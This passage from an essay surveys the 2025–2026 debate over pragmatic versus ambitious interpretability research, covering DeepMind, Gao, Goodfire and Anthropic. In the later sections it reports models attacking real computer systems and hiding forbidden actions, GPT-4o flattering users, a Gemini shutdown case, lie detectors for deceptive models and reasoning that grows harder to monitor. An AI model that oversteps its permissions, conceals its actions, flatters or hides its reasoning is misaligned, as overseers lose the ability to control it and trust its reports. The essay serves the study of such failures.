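A proxy task can also mislead. In the team's example, a lie detector might score perfectly because every lie in the test comes with an internal admission, such as the thought "I should lie now", and then fail on a model that deceives people more subtly. This is Caruana's objection applied to the tool instead of the model. The team's answer is to keep asking how a tool could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal, which is sensible but depends on somebody thinking of the right possibility.

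*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and measured results will end up pursuing only the results. Its example is tools that describe a network's activations in words. These tools may invent the thoughts they report, and users can't trace a description back to the part of the activations it came from. This is a fair criticism of the tools but a less convincing one of the pragmatic programme, because a task that required the descriptions to be true would expose the same fault.

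### Waiting for understanding to pay off

Defenders of the older goal reply that understanding often becomes useful late and in ways nobody planned. Potts cites number theory, which seemed useless until modern encryption, and neural networks, which much of the field once mocked. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the same point with Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have said in advance what uses their theories would have, let alone within ten years.

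These examples show that banning such research would be a mistake. They are little help in deciding how much of it to fund, because they leave out the neglected subjects that never succeeded. Number theory also took many centuries to find a use in encryption, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long. The example of neural networks partly supports the other side, because LeCun complained that people neglected them even though they already worked in practice.

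Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that interpretability still had no success story in safety. That year, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions, without any help from studying its internals. Interpretability had, however, helped improve models. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for seeing what a network responds to and found a design that classified images more accurately. Such cases show that interpretability can be useful, but greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make a classifier safer.

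Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse models, gave a different defence of interpretability four days after the DeepMind programme appeared. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each run gives a little information that may mislead. It compares interpretability to using a debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything, and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ from today's, and thinks people are more likely to notice that a safety method is about to stop working if they know why it worked.

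Gao accepts the demand for measurement but would measure understanding itself. Researchers can check, for instance, whether a circuit still does its task when they disable everything outside it. In 2022 the best-known explanation of a simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Gao says the sparse models need only about half a dozen much smaller parts for a similar behaviour. However, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

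One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible, because answering a question about a network with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer, which means accounting for all of it. The commenter also asked why the approach should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if its goal is only to give better answers than other methods. Another commenter thought the ambitious approach had more potential, because someone who understood the cause of a problem could correct it directly instead of adjusting the model until a detector no longer flagged it. The best reason to want more than a working detector is to avoid that kind of adjustment, which Amodei had warned against.

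Researchers continued trying to reverse-engineer networks after DeepMind changed its plan. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full-time on the pragmatic approach. The same site's page on *Reverse engineering* estimated that 100 to 200 people were trying to work out networks' mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues had written that some of the field should continue open-ended research, though they disagreed among themselves about how much.

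### The position at the end of 2026

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, now argue that networks are much easier to read than most of the field believed. Neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are usually explained by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by mixing them together. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts. Cammarata says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one old image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in versions with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are also predictable and that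 people can describe them concisely.

If this is right, the failures of sparse autoencoders may reflect the limits of that method more than the nature of networks. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. To meet DeepMind's standard, someone would still have to use a readable neuron to find a problem that a linear probe, or a conversation with the model, would have missed.

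Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work. Over the past year it has turned to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies that describe models' thinking in less detail. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

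DeepMind's team had changed course mainly because the ambitious work had been disappointing and better tasks had become available. Lindsey puts more weight on what investigators and developers need. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers need to predict how training will change a model, since attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

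Lindsey's other reason is that the easier alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the shutdown case, DeepMind's researchers could stop after reading what Gemini had written. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, investigators will more often have to choose between experimenting on its behaviour and examining its internals.
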